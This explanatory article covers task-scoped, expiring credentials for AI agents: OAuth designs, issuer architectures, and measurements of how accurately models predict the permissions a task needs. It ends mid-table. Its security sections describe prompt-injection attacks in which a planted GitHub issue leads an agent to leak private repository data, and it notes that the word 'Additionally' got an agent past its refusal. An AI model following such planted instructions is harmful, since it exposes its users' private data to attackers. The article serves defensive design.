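# Just-in-time and task-scoped credentials issued to AI agents by trusted components

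## What is a task-scoped credential, and why give one to an AI agent?

A task-scoped credential is a token or key that gives an AI agent only the permissions it needs for one task and stops working soon after the task ends. An agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, change a file or send a message. The usual alternative is standing access, where the agent always holds every permission it might need. Standing access is more convenient, but it means that a mistake or deception during a minor task can affect everything the agent has access to.

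### Tools, permissions and credentials

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as working in a loop. The user states a task in ordinary language, the model picks a tool and calls it, the result comes back as text, and the model reads that text and picks the next call, until the task is complete. The tool connects to a service that holds the data or performs the action. Take a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the site where programmers keep their code in "repositories" and report bugs in threads called "issues". The assistant reaches GitHub through the GitHub MCP server, a program that presents GitHub's operations as tools the model can call. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for presenting tools to models.) GitHub receives the call with a credential attached, not the user's request,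 and checks whether the credential covers the call.

A permission is one allowed operation on one resource, such as reading the issues of one repository. A grant is the decision to give an agent one or more permissions. A credential is the token or key the agent uses to exercise them, and its scope is the full set of operations and resources it covers. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) distinguish permission, grant and credential in much the same way in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. The distinction matters because a credential's scope may not match the grant. A manager may decide that an agent should read the issues of one repository, but give it an existing token that covers fifty. The service enforces only the token's scope, so the agent can access all fifty.

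*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes tool availability, which shows what an agent can invoke, from authorisation, which governs what it may do. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its own server would hide any tool that an older "classic" token cannot use. With a newer "fine-grained" token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's programming interface refuses whatever the token does not cover. An assistant may therefore see a tool for writing code but get an error every time it calls it.

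Users can also limit the menu to a few named tools, a feature that GitHub (2025) introduced largely to shorten the text the model has to read. The token keeps all its permissions when the menu is shortened, so anything else that gets hold of the token can use them all.

The assistant's power depends on the token. By Parkinson and colleagues' count, a classic token with GitHub's "repo" scope gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising one repository's open issues takes only two read-only tools in that repository. Even a careful user could not have narrowed the classic token to fit this task, because none of the scopes listed in GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* is specific to a single repository. The "repo" scope covers code, collaborators, invitations and more, in both public and private repositories. A scope never gives a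 token more access than its owner has, but that limit offers little protection when the owner is a senior engineer with access to everything.

A fine-grained token is better because its owner can limit it to chosen repositories and permissions, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, although it can still read every public repository on the site. It is still not task-scoped, because a person has to create it by hand in a web form, can keep no more than 50 of them, and can set it to last for months or never expire.

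Access can also be brief but broad. Many companies already use just-in-time access, which gives staff extra permissions on request and removes them soon afterwards. Noyan (2026) observes in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that such systems do not work out the permissions from the content of the task. Administrator rights granted for an hour, for example, are still broad. A task-scoped credential has to be both narrow and brief, and because no person could fill in a form for every task an agent performs, a trusted component has to issue it. That component, called the issuer, may be a model, a rule-based policy engine or both.

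### The planted issue

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed how an attacker can exploit an AI agent that has a broad token. The attack described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) requires only a user with one public repository and some private ones. Anyone on GitHub can open an issue on a public repository, so the attacker opens one that contains instructions for an AI agent. When the user asks the agent to look at the open issues, it reads the planted one and follows the instructions. It takes information from the private repositories and publishes it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where the attacker can read it. In the demonstration, the agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, disclosed details of the user's private projects, plan to move to South America and salary.

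The researchers had prepared these repositories themselves, and their company sells defences against such attacks, so this shows that the attack is possible but not how often it happens. Still, every step used ordinary tools in the normal way. Invariant Labs stressed that the server's code contained no flaw for GitHub to patch. The attacker used the user's authority without stealing a password. By default, the program running the agent asks the user to confirm each tool call, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

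In prompt injection, someone plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. It is hard to train agents to resist this, because much of their usefulness comes from taking up new instructions as they work. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a harmless case in which an agent sets out to summarise one issue, finds that it depends on a second, and summarises both. They distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Agents currently have little reliable information about where an instruction came from.

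The underlying mistake predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it would also write debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, and the company lost its billing information. A confused deputy is a program that, like this compiler, uses one party's authority to act on an object that another party named.

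Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries the authority to use it. The compiler would use its own capability to write its statistics and the one the user supplied to write its debugging output.

The GitHub assistant is a deputy in the same position, since the attacker names the private repositories and the user's token opens them. But Hardy's remedy only partly applies. The compiler had separate lines of code for its two jobs, so a programmer could give each its own capability. A language model takes in the user's request and the planted issue as one run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends viewing the attack as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable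 deputy". If nobody can guarantee that the assistant will keep the user's instructions separate from the attacker's, it should have little authority in the first place.

Parkinson and colleagues point out that a fine-grained token with read-only access to the one repository would have prevented the attack. The attack would have failed at two points, because the assistant could neither have read the private code nor opened the pull request, even if the planted issue had still fooled the model.

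GitHub's later measures mainly filter what the agent reads. The server now strips invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues, but this doesn't remove instructions written in visible text. An optional lockdown mode also withholds content written by anyone who lacks permission to change the code. In a public project whose bug reports come from strangers, this removes much of the material the agent would summarise.

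The same kind of attack worked again a year later. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) describes how the security company Noma made GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a newer product for running agents, leak data from an organisation's private repositories. This attack also began with a crafted issue on a public repository. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) reports that the workflow had standing read access to all of the organisation's repositories. Cross adds that the agent at first refused the injected command, but the word "Additionally" was enough to get past its guardrails.

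### Jobs, roles and tasks

A broad token violates the principle of least privilege, one of eight principles for designing protection mechanisms that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This wording ties privileges to the job being done rather than to the person or their position. Their first reason for the principle was to limit damage from accidents or errors, more than from attacks. They added that when a question of misuse arises, fewer programs could be responsible and so fewer need auditing, and they compared the rule to the military's "need-to-know".

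Companies gave out permissions by role because working out what each employee needs for each piece of work, and changing the settings every time, takes more hours than anyone will pay for. An accountant, for example, got whatever accountants might need. Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures that suggest how far permissions came to exceed what was needed. In one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, accounts used 1% of the permissions they held. Out of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, 99.8% had more permissions than they required. The excess persists because the people who hold it mostly don't use it, but an agent that has just read an issue planted by an attacker might.

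Phone apps could be given tighter permissions, because an app has a fixed purpose and its developer can declare in advance what it needs. No developer can do this for an agent, because the minimum privileges it needs depend on the task the user types. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service much like GitHub, saying that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but should have no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of privileges.

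Noyan argues that the typed task also makes it practical at last to set permissions by task. An agent receives its task as text, whereas an employee's task is spread across conversations and the employee's own memory. Another program can read that text and turn it into a set of permissions in milliseconds, without an administrator working through a queue of tickets. The design keeps the role as a role ceiling, a limit fixed in advance for an agent or a department, which no grant for a task may exceed.

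This is a good argument about effort, but it doesn't settle whether the permissions granted will be accurate. A task description that a program can read may still leave out much of what the task involves. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that users often underspecify their tasks, and an attacker can often write the material that would fill the gaps. The issuer can then over-grant, giving a permission the task does not need, or under-grant, withholding one that it does. Parkinson and colleagues' example continues in a way that shows how people get pushed towards over-granting. After reading the summary, the user asks the assistant to fix a failing build, which means writing code, and the task after that may need another repository. The token that would have stopped the attack also blocks this new work. Anyone who has to make a new token at each such step will sooner or later make one broad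 token and leave it in place.

### What the arrangement takes on trust

Any scheme of this kind has to trust some components. The working assumption throughout is that the agent may be mistaken, misled or hostile, and that the same is true of anything it reads, including web pages, issues and the descriptions of its own tools. Parkinson and colleagues, who use a threat model like this, also distrust any other agents that the first one enlists. They distrust tool servers too, because a server can use the full scope of any credential it holds. They trust the issuer, the service's own checks, the stored limits that the issuer applies, and an append-only log. They assume that the system's owners mean well but can make mistakes.

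These assumptions are harder to meet than they seem. The service's checks protect data only if every access to every object goes through them, a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. Parkinson and colleagues require the equivalent for the issuer, that every route by which the agent can act passes through it, and they call this the most demanding of their assumptions. If an old classic token is still in a settings file that the agent can open, the agent can use that token instead, and the narrow one protects nothing.

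The two designs trust different kinds of issuer. Parkinson and colleagues trust one that applies fixed limits and arithmetic, and they treat any language model that advises it as a possible adversary. Noyan puts a trained model inside the trusted part, where it predicts permissions from the task description, and concedes that this is the strongest assumption in the design. An attacker may be able to influence the description, which would lead the model to grant more permissions than the task needs. Persuasion doesn't affect fixed rules, but they can't work out what a written description requires. Any component that interprets the description is exposed to its contents, so trust in the issuer is provisional, and false task descriptions and persuasive agents will test it.

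## How does a request become an expiring credential?

The issuer records the task, derives the permissions the task needs, reduces them to fit fixed limits and creates a credential. The service then checks every call against that credential until it expires or someone revokes it. Most designs build on OAuth, an open standard already used to let one program act for a user at another company's service.

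### OAuth in brief

When a user connects an app to a Google account, the app sends the user to Google's login page. The user signs in and consents, and Google gives the app a temporary access token to attach to its requests, so the app never handles the password. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) use this example in *MiniScope*, a paper on a permission system for agents. The access token is the credential, and the part of Google that issues it is the authorisation server, OAuth's term for the issuer. In OAuth, "scope" has the narrower meaning of a label, defined by the service's developers, that permits a fixed list of operations.

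*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade one token for another. The platform running an agent can present a token that represents the user and receive a narrower one that names both the user and the agent.

Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it, even if the task changes halfway through. The issuer therefore has to set the limits in advance, or another component has to check them later.

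### From request to token

Suppose a user asks the coding assistant to summarise the open issues in a repository called "webshop". The issuer needs a record of this task, and designs differ in who writes it. In MiniScope, the agent submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make. In *Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026), the agent's software submits a structured statement of the goal, the services involved and an end date. The authorisation server treats this statement as untrusted. *The Agent Access Model*, by Silverlock at the network company Cloudflare, proposes that a person or a trusted system write a template once for each type of task.

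When an agent's authority is set also matters, because an agent that has already read an issue planted by an attacker may include the attacker's wishes in its plan. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets the upper limit on the agent's authority for the whole task before any repository text or tool output is available.

The issuer next derives permissions from the record, either by rule or with a model's help. MiniScope uses a rule that looks up which OAuth scopes allow each planned call, then picks the set of scopes that covers every call with the lowest total weight. A scope weighs more the more operations it allows. The webshop task needs permission to read issues in one repository.

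Fixed limits come next, and most of them amount to an intersection:

granted = needed ∩ role ceiling ∩ user's own access

The intersection (∩) keeps only the permissions that appear in every set. It tests permissions one at a time, so it can't catch two that are dangerous together, such as reading private code and posting in a public repository. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* therefore adds forbidden combinations, which are permissions an agent must not hold together, even though each may be acceptable alone.

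GitHub can already create a credential this narrow. An organisation installs a GitHub App, a program with a stated set of permissions, and the app can then request "installation tokens". Here the issuer would control the app. It would sign a request naming the repository "webshop" and the permission to read issues, and GitHub would return a token with its expiry time, permissions and repositories. The token lasts one hour and can never exceed what the organisation granted the app. However, if the request leaves out the repositories, the token covers every repository the app can reach, and if it leaves out the permissions, the token carries all of the app's permissions. A bug that drops either field would therefore grant too much access without causing an error.

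Since April 2026, GitHub has been moving these tokens to a signed format of about 520 characters, which only GitHub is meant to read. The table below therefore uses the format that McGuinness proposes to illustrate what a token for the webshop task would contain.

| Field | Value for the webshop task | Which component checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The company's authorisation server | The service verifies the issuer's signature |
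| Audience | GitHub | The service rejects tokens meant for another service |
| User | The developer who made the request | The service treats this person as the one the agent acts for |
| Agent | The coding assistant | The issuer authenticates the agent before issuing |
| Permissions | Read issues in "webshop" | The service compares every call with this field |
| Expiry | Five minutes after issue | The service refuses later calls |
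| Holder's key | A fingerprint of the holder's public key | The service makes the caller prove it has the matching private key, so a thief can't replay the token |
| Task | An identifier, and a fingerprint of the approved permissions | The issuer checks that the task is still active before issuing another token; the service can insist that the field is present |

GitHub's request for an installation token has fields for repositories and permissions but none for a task, so the issuer has to keep its own record of which token was issued for which task.

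The assistant now lists the webshop issues, and the service allows it. If an issue contains an instruction to open a private repository and the assistant follows it, the service refuses, because the permissions field doesn't cover that call. The service has to check each call because the software around the agent often doesn't. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of common agent frameworks, which limited the tools an agent could see but did not authorise each call by default. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) similarly hold that authorisation should happen when an agent calls a tool, rather than when it receives a broad credential.

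### The approved task as an object

Summarising issues takes minutes, but some tasks last longer than a token should. McGuinness's running example is an agent that reconciles a company's third-quarter invoices and posts adjustments under $500. It has permission to work until the end of December, so it will need many tokens. Ordinary OAuth doesn't tie those tokens to the task, so each token can be valid and each request within scope even after the user has withdrawn approval.

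The draft adds a "Mission", a stored record of the approved task with its own lifetime. The authorisation server derives permissions from the submitted statement and shows them to a person for approval. It must show the permissions, not just the goal, because the permissions may not match the goal. After approval, the server stores the task and the permissions with a cryptographic fingerprint of each, so that an auditor can detect later changes.

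Every token issued under the Mission must stay within the approved permissions. Before issuing or renewing a token, the server checks that the Mission is active and refuses if someone has revoked it or its end date has passed. The agent needs a new approval to get broader access. The submitted statement can also cap the number of times the server issues tokens. The invoice example allows 200 issuances. If each produces one five-minute token, the agent gets less than 17 hours of access over about eleven weeks.

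McGuinness published this in July 2026 as an individual draft, not an adopted standard. *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026) drafts a similar layer for a different protocol. In that layer, the agent proposes a mission and an authority approves it. Neither draft makes servers derive permissions uniformly. McGuinness expects two servers to derive different permissions from the same statement because each applies its own policy, so the draft standardises the form of the result. A server that uses a model to derive permissions from free text may get different results from the same text.

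The draft also leaves checking individual actions to a separate layer. The issuer creates the token before the agent makes its calls, so it can't know what they will contain. It can write the $500 limit into the token, and a service that follows the draft must refuse the request if it can't enforce that limit. But the limit applies to each adjustment, and the draft defines no running total, so a misled agent could post repeated $499 adjustments, each within its permissions. The permissions also can't express a rule such as "may read secrets and may write documents, but may not write secrets into documents".

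Separating the jobs of issuing and checking tokens lets the service check a token without contacting the issuer. McGuinness considers issuance controls sufficient for low-risk work with narrow permissions and short-lived tokens, but wants each consequential action evaluated as it happens. An organisation that adopted only issuance controls would still be trusting the agent with everything it had been approved to do.

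### Who holds the credential?

In MiniScope, unlike the designs described so far, the agent holds only a session token, which Gmail and Slack don't recognize. A broker between the agent and the services checks each call against the permissions linked to that session and attaches the user's real credential if the call passes. Zhu and colleagues explain that if the broker handed over the credential instead, an agent could obtain it by submitting a harmless plan and then use it for something else. In their tests, the broker added between 1% and 6% to response times.

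MiniScope asks the user to approve new permissions and normally discards them at the end of the session, which is a conversation that may contain several tasks. If the user chooses "Always allow", the permission carries into every later session, which recreates standing access. The broker stores the real credentials for every connected service, so it is a more valuable target than any single agent.

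Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes a "credential gateway" that keeps the master keys and gives the agent temporary credentials, which the service itself enforces. Red Hat built a version for Amazon's cloud storage and demonstrated it with credentials that lasted 15 minutes. In its example, the agent and a user called Alice are both allowed to read engineering and finance files, so the gateway requests a credential for both folders. Another user, Carol, is allowed to read only personnel files, which the agent is not allowed to read, so the gateway refuses to issue a credential.

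The calculation doesn't include the task, so if Alice wants a summary of one engineering document, the agent still receives access to the finance folder. The credential is short-lived and limited to what Alice and the agent are both allowed to access, but it isn't task-scoped. Amazon's own check, which Red Hat also presents as a safeguard against faults in the gateway, is only a partial one because Amazon enforces limits that the gateway writes. If the gateway calculated those limits wrongly, the agent's access could extend as far as the broader role behind the credential allows.

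Cloudflare's design keeps the proof key in the harness, the program that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, so the AI model never sees the key. At the start of a task, the system takes the permissions that the template, the user and the agent service have in common, applies the data owner's policies, and issues a credential that expires by the end of the task. The harness checks each tool call, and a separate network control blocks connections to destinations that the task doesn't need.

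Silverlock adds a Trust Ratchet, which removes permissions during a task and never restores them. In his example, an agent has ten minutes to compare a payment processor's report with two ledgers and post a summary to the finance team. It is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. When the report arrives, the harness withholds it from the agent until the ratchet has removed access to the processor and its support desk. A memo in one ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The original grant covered support cases, but the harness now blocks them. The summary has a fixed format with no free text, which limits how much data the agent could leak through it.

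Cloudflare is describing its own proposed design here, and the example is a walk-through, not an experiment. The example works because someone had already classified the report as sensitive and decided which routes to close. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak through a compromised approved destination or a path outside the controls, and that a coarse policy will block harmless work. He also doesn't think anyone can yet build the model end to end for an agent shared by several people with different permissions.

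### Services that accept only broad keys

An issuer can't create a narrower credential than the service supports. Zhu and colleagues counted only five scopes for 81 operations in Google's storage service. Red Hat lists Slack as a service without fine-grained credentials, but Zhu and colleagues counted 84 scopes for its 247 operations. Slack can evidently separate many kinds of operation, so the difficulty may be limiting a token to particular channels or messages.

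For such services, Red Hat plans to keep the broad key in the gateway and have the gateway block any call outside the grant. The service would accept any call made with that key, so the limit depends entirely on the gateway's code and on the agent having no other route to the service. Red Hat therefore prefers services that enforce the limits themselves. Databases offer a better option because the gateway can create a temporary user with rights to a few tables. As of June 2026, only the Amazon version existed, and the GitHub, database and Slack versions were still planned.

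Older OAuth services pose a milder form of the problem. A service that reads only scope labels can enforce "may write journal entries" but not the $500 limit, because a label can't express it. McGuinness requires organisations that rely on such limits to route the call through a component that can enforce them.

### Handing work to another agent

Agents often pass part of a task to a helper, and the simplest way to do this is to pass on their own token. The helper then holds permissions it doesn't need. Surapani and colleagues argue that authority should only narrow as it passes from one agent to the next, and that a helper should get no more than its subtask needs. Token exchange makes this possible but doesn't ensure it, as Silverlock notes, because the authorisation server's policy determines what the new token contains.

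McGuinness's draft requires the helper's token to cover only resources and operations that the first agent's token covers, and to keep or tighten every limit. For example, a $500 ceiling can be lowered to $200 but not removed. The agent also can't delegate a permission unless the approved Mission allows it. In the invoice example, the agent may delegate the right to read invoices but not the right to post adjustments, so the server removes the posting right from the helper's token. The helper must also use its own key.

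A depth limit controls how many times agents can pass a permission along, but not how many helpers one agent can enlist. To limit that number, an organisation has to list the permitted helpers. A helper can't get more permissions than the agent before it, but it may still get far more than its subtask needs. In CapScope, the agent that hands over the work also proposes the helper's permissions, so a misled agent can pass on too many, up to the ceiling for the whole task.

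Red Hat is watching Biscuit, a newer token format that few services accept yet. Any holder of a Biscuit token can add restrictions to it but can't remove them.

### Expiry and withdrawal

The webshop summary might take two minutes, but GitHub's installation token works for an hour. The issuer can revoke the token when the task ends, which GitHub has allowed through its API since 2020. If the issuer crashes or misses the end of the task, the token stays live for the other 58 minutes. *CreepScope* (2026) measures the authority agents retain after using it, and treats this separately from whether each call was authorised correctly, since a system can authorise every call correctly and still leave an agent with access it has finished using.

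Anyone who finds certain kinds of leaked GitHub tokens can have them revoked without logging in, but GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* doesn't list installation tokens among them. GitHub does automatically revoke an app's token if someone publishes it in a public repository.

Revoking a Mission stops new tokens at once, but tokens already issued continue to work until they expire, because the service checks them without contacting the issuer. With the draft's example tokens, the agent keeps access for at most five minutes after revocation. That is still a long time for software, and Silverlock warns that an agent could read a table and send it elsewhere before controls designed for human speed react.

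The service can instead check the token with the issuer on every call, using an optional OAuth feature called introspection. This shortens the delay before a revocation takes effect, but it adds a request to each call and makes the service depend on the issuer being reachable. Introspection doesn't reverse completed actions, and a request that passed the check just before the revocation may still be running.

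Cloudflare's ratchet deals with more of these leftovers. When it removes a permission, each component must clear its cached decisions and confirm that it has adopted the new limits. The harness cancels old work or lets it finish, and the network control closes open connections or authorises them again. The harness releases the sensitive data only after every component has confirmed. This works because the agent hasn't seen the data yet, so the system can still hold it back. If a user instead revokes access after noticing something wrong, the agent may already have the data.

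## Can a model work out which permissions a task needs?

A model can usually work out which permissions a short task needs when it needs only one or two, but it does worse as the number grows. In the most detailed test so far, Noyan found that a small trained model left out a needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 23%. Whether these error rates are acceptable depends largely on how one counts the mistakes.

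### Counting an issuer's mistakes

Suppose a task requires reading a database and emailing a customer, and the issuer lets the agent read the database, read a mailbox and call outside websites. Only the database permission is both needed and granted. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needs, which is 1/3. Recall is the share of needed permissions that the issuer granted, which is 1/2. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.4.

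These shares can look good while many tasks fail, because one missing permission may be enough to stop a task. Noyan therefore also reports the fraction of tasks with at least one over-grant ("overshoot") and the fraction with at least one under-grant ("undershoot"). The task above counts towards both.

Granting too many permissions gives a misled agent more to misuse. Granting too few doesn't help an attacker, but the task fails or the user has to deal with a request for more access.

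To count a model's mistakes, someone must first decide which permissions each task needs. Records of past work can't settle this because, as *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out, the log of a successful run shows which files an agent opened but not whether it needed them.

### A small classifier against Claude Haiku 4.5

Noyan built a set of 600 tasks for an invented company with six departments and labelled each task with the fewest permissions it needs. The 15 possible permissions, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company, fall into three tiers of risk. A language model wrote the tasks and, in a separate pass, the labels. Noyan's earlier paper reports a human check of 60 tasks, in which agreement reached 0.967 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This was measured after the reviewers had settled disputed cases, so it overstates how often people would agree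 independently.

Noyan also revised the tasks and the company's policy together until only 3 tasks exceeded their department's role ceiling, down from 46. Few real companies have reconciled their policies with their daily work in this way, so an issuer would probably do worse at a typical company.

The issuer in the main experiment is RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It takes the task description and gives each of the 15 permissions a score between 0 and 1, instead of generating text. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks, which took about fourteen minutes on one modest graphics card, and kept the other 100 for testing.

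Noyan compared it mainly with Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small general-purpose model of late 2025, which had no special training. Haiku's prompt contained the list of permissions, six worked examples and an instruction to give a confidence score for each permission. Noyan also tried a much simpler method based on word frequencies, which left 43% of tasks without a permission they needed, so the job needs a language model of some kind.

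The two models had nearly the same F1 score, 0.881 for RoBERTa and 0.886 for Haiku. These scores are averages over the 15 permissions, so a rare permission counts as much as a common one. Haiku over-granted more often than RoBERTa (on 42% of tasks, against 23%) and under-granted less often (11%, against 21%). RoBERTa's average precision was 0.897, against 0.842 for Haiku.

Noyan prefers RoBERTa for a security gate because granting too few permissions gives an attacker nothing. This is clearly right if the issuer only logs suspicious requests, since no task is then blocked. If the issuer controls real credentials, one task in five stalls, and Noyan accepts that a company that can't tolerate this may do better with Haiku.

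The small model also has practical advantages. Its weights stay fixed, whereas a provider can update a hosted model without telling the company and change how readily it grants permissions. The company can also run RoBERTa on its own machines, so task descriptions never leave its network.

RoBERTa's tie with Haiku is less impressive than it sounds, because RoBERTa learned from 500 labelled tasks and Haiku was given six. The result therefore partly shows the value of labelled examples, which a company would have to produce for itself. Haiku was also far from the strongest model available. With only 100 test tasks, an observed undershoot of 21% is compatible with a true rate of about 14% to 30%. The training and test tasks came from the same six departments, so we don't know how the classifier would handle tasks from a new department.

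### Choosing a threshold

The issuer grants a permission only if its score reaches a threshold, which a company can set higher for dangerous permissions. The figures above for RoBERTa come from the setting "0.7/0.5/0.3", which requires a score of at least 0.7 for permissions in Tier 1 (the riskiest), 0.5 for Tier 2 and 0.3 for Tier 3.

Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard that a classifier must meet before it could block real tasks. It needed an average precision of at least 0.90 and had to leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed. Neither model met the standard at any of the six settings.

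| Threshold (Tier 1/2/3) | RoBERTa precision | RoBERTa tasks left short | Haiku precision | Haiku tasks left short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all | 0.941 | 27% | 0.895 | 22% |
| 0.8/0.6/0.4 | 0.915 | 21% | 0.865 | 14% |
| 0.7/0.5/0.3 | 0.897 | 21% | 0.842 | 11% |
| 0.5 for all | 0.898 | 22% | 0.848 | 11% |
| 0.6/0.4/0.2 | 0.885 | 18% | 0.816 | 11% |
| 0.5/0.3/0.1 | 0.832 | 16% | 0.697 | 10% |
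| Noyan's standard | at least 0.90 | under 10% | at least 0.90 | under 10% |

The two conditions conflict because a higher threshold removes doubtful permissions, including some the task needed. RoBERTa meets the precision condition at the two strictest settings, but even at its loosest setting it leaves 16% of tasks without all the permissions they need. Haiku nearly meets each condition, but at opposite ends of the table. Noyan recommends 0.8/0.6/0.4 as the best compromise for RoBERTa.

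At the recommended setting, three of the 15 permissions cause 58% of RoBERTa's over-grants. All three are for reading (databases, email and the company wiki). Noyan calculated that if a fixed list of approved cases, instead of the model, decided when an agent may send email outside the company, precision would rise from 0.915 to 0.940 and the share of tasks lacking a permission they need would fall from 21% to 18%. That would still miss the standard by a wide margin, because the under-grants are spread almost evenly over twelve permissions and no single fix would remove many of them.

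Noyan concludes that the list of permissions now matters more than the classifier. If the list has a single "read a database" entry for both a table of office addresses and a table of salaries, no classifier can grant access to one without the other. This explains well why some over-grants are so dangerous, and finer permissions, perhaps down to the exact arguments of a call, would help.

It doesn't explain the under-grants, though. Haiku used the same list and granted too few permissions for about half as many tasks, so many of RoBERTa's omissions must come from the model itself. A longer list would also require the model to judge more permissions correctly for each task.

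### What the 84.4% measures

Noyan's headline result is that the role ceiling and the classifier together remove 84.4% of the "attack surface". To calculate this, Noyan counts each Tier 1 permission as 3 points, each Tier 2 permission as 2 and each Tier 3 permission as 1. The list has four, eight and three of these respectively, so an agent that holds everything scores

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

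The role ceiling alone removes 8.65 of the average task's 31 points (27.9%), leaving 22.35. The role ceiling and the classifier together, at the recommended setting, remove 26.15 points (84.4%), leaving 4.85.

The role ceiling is a harder baseline to beat than an agent that holds all 15 permissions, and it is closer to what companies already do. Compared with the role ceiling, the classifier removes 17.5 of the 22.35 remaining points, or 78.3%. This is the better figure for the advantage of granting permissions by task instead of by role.

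Both percentages count every permission removed as a success, even if the task needed it, so an issuer that granted nothing would score 100%. For example, adding the role ceiling to the classifier raised the score from 84.2% to 84.4% by removing two permissions, both of which the tasks needed. The share of tasks lacking permissions they needed rose from 21% to 23%.

Noyan reports that over-grants at this setting are worth 0.53 points per task on average, so about 4.3 of the 4.85 remaining points belong to permissions the tasks needed. A perfect issuer would keep those and restore the permissions that 23% of tasks lacked, which are worth at least 0.23 points per task on average, so it would remove at most about 85% of the 31 points. The classifier removes practically the same share, 84.4%, even though it leaves nearly a quarter of tasks unable to finish. The attack-surface figure is therefore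 useful for comparing broad arrangements, such as roles against tasks, but not for distinguishing an accurate issuer from one that grants too few permissions.

The average weight of over-grants is a more informative measure of accuracy. At 0.7/0.5/0.3 it was 0.63 points for RoBERTa and 1.12 for Haiku. The lowest figure at any setting was 0.42 for RoBERTa and 0.67 for Haiku. Permission to read databases, a Tier 1 permission that RoBERTa often grants unnecessarily, accounts for 34% of the total at the recommended setting. But this measure has the opposite flaw, since an issuer that granted nothing would score a perfect zero, so it too has to be read alongside the share of tasks that didn't get all the permissions they needed.

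Noyan's three rules against forbidden combinations of permissions didn't change the score, because none of them fired on the combined output of the ceiling and classifier. One rule removes the permission to call outside websites if the agent can also read a database, except in the data and analytics department, whose policy allows both. Without the departmental exemptions, the rules fired on seven of the 100 tasks and removed a correctly predicted permission in six of them. This raised the share of tasks left without a permission they needed to 28%. A rule like this is more useful as a backstop, and Noyan tested it separately with the classifier bypassed.

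### Checking the agent's request against the task

Noyan's classifier predicts the whole set of permissions before the agent acts. The issuer can instead wait for the agent to request permissions, then judge whether each request fits the task. El Helou, Troiani and colleagues tested this approach at Cisco in *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (2025).

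Cisco's design puts a trusted proxy between the user and the agent. The proxy receives the user's prompt, keeps a copy and passes it to the agent with an identification number. When the agent needs a token, it sends the proxy a list of the scopes it requests, along with the same number. The proxy attaches the original prompt and forwards both to the authorisation server, which compares the list with the prompt and issues a token for the scopes that match. An ordinary OAuth server receives only the list. Because the prompt comes from the proxy, the agent can't misreport what the user asked for, though it can still request too many scopes.

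The researchers built two versions of the comparison. In the first, a trusted model reads the task and writes a description of the ideal tool for it. An embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that similar meanings are close together, then finds the real tool whose description is closest. The server approves the request if the agent asked for that tool and the match is close enough. This version can pick only one tool, so it doesn't suit tasks that need several.

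In the second version, the server shows a language model the task and one requested tool's name and description, and asks whether the tool suits the task. It repeats this for every tool on the agent's list. The model doesn't need to see the other tools, so this works even when there are hundreds.

To test both, the team built the ASTRA dataset from 12 real MCP servers, the smallest with 10 tools and the largest, GitHub's, with 90. They picked sets of one, two or three tools from the same server and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write tasks that would require those tools without naming them. The dataset's public page, Outshift by Cisco's *ASTRA*, gives 352 × 3 = 1,056 tasks for each number of tools. The team then simulated correct and incorrect requests. Four-fifths of the incorrect ones were for a different tool on the same server, and the rest for a tool on an unrelated server. For comparison, they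 ran the same test on tasks from Toucan, an existing public dataset.

On tasks that need a single tool, the embedding method almost never approved a wrong tool (precision 0.99) but refused nearly half of the right ones (recall 0.55). The language model, also GPT-4o, had much higher recall (0.99) and slightly lower precision (0.93). The table below shows its results on harder tasks. The last column, which isn't from the study, estimates the share of tasks that would get every tool they need. It is the product of the recall for each tool, assuming that errors are independent.

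| Tools needed | Dataset | Precision | Recall | Tasks that get every tool (estimate) |
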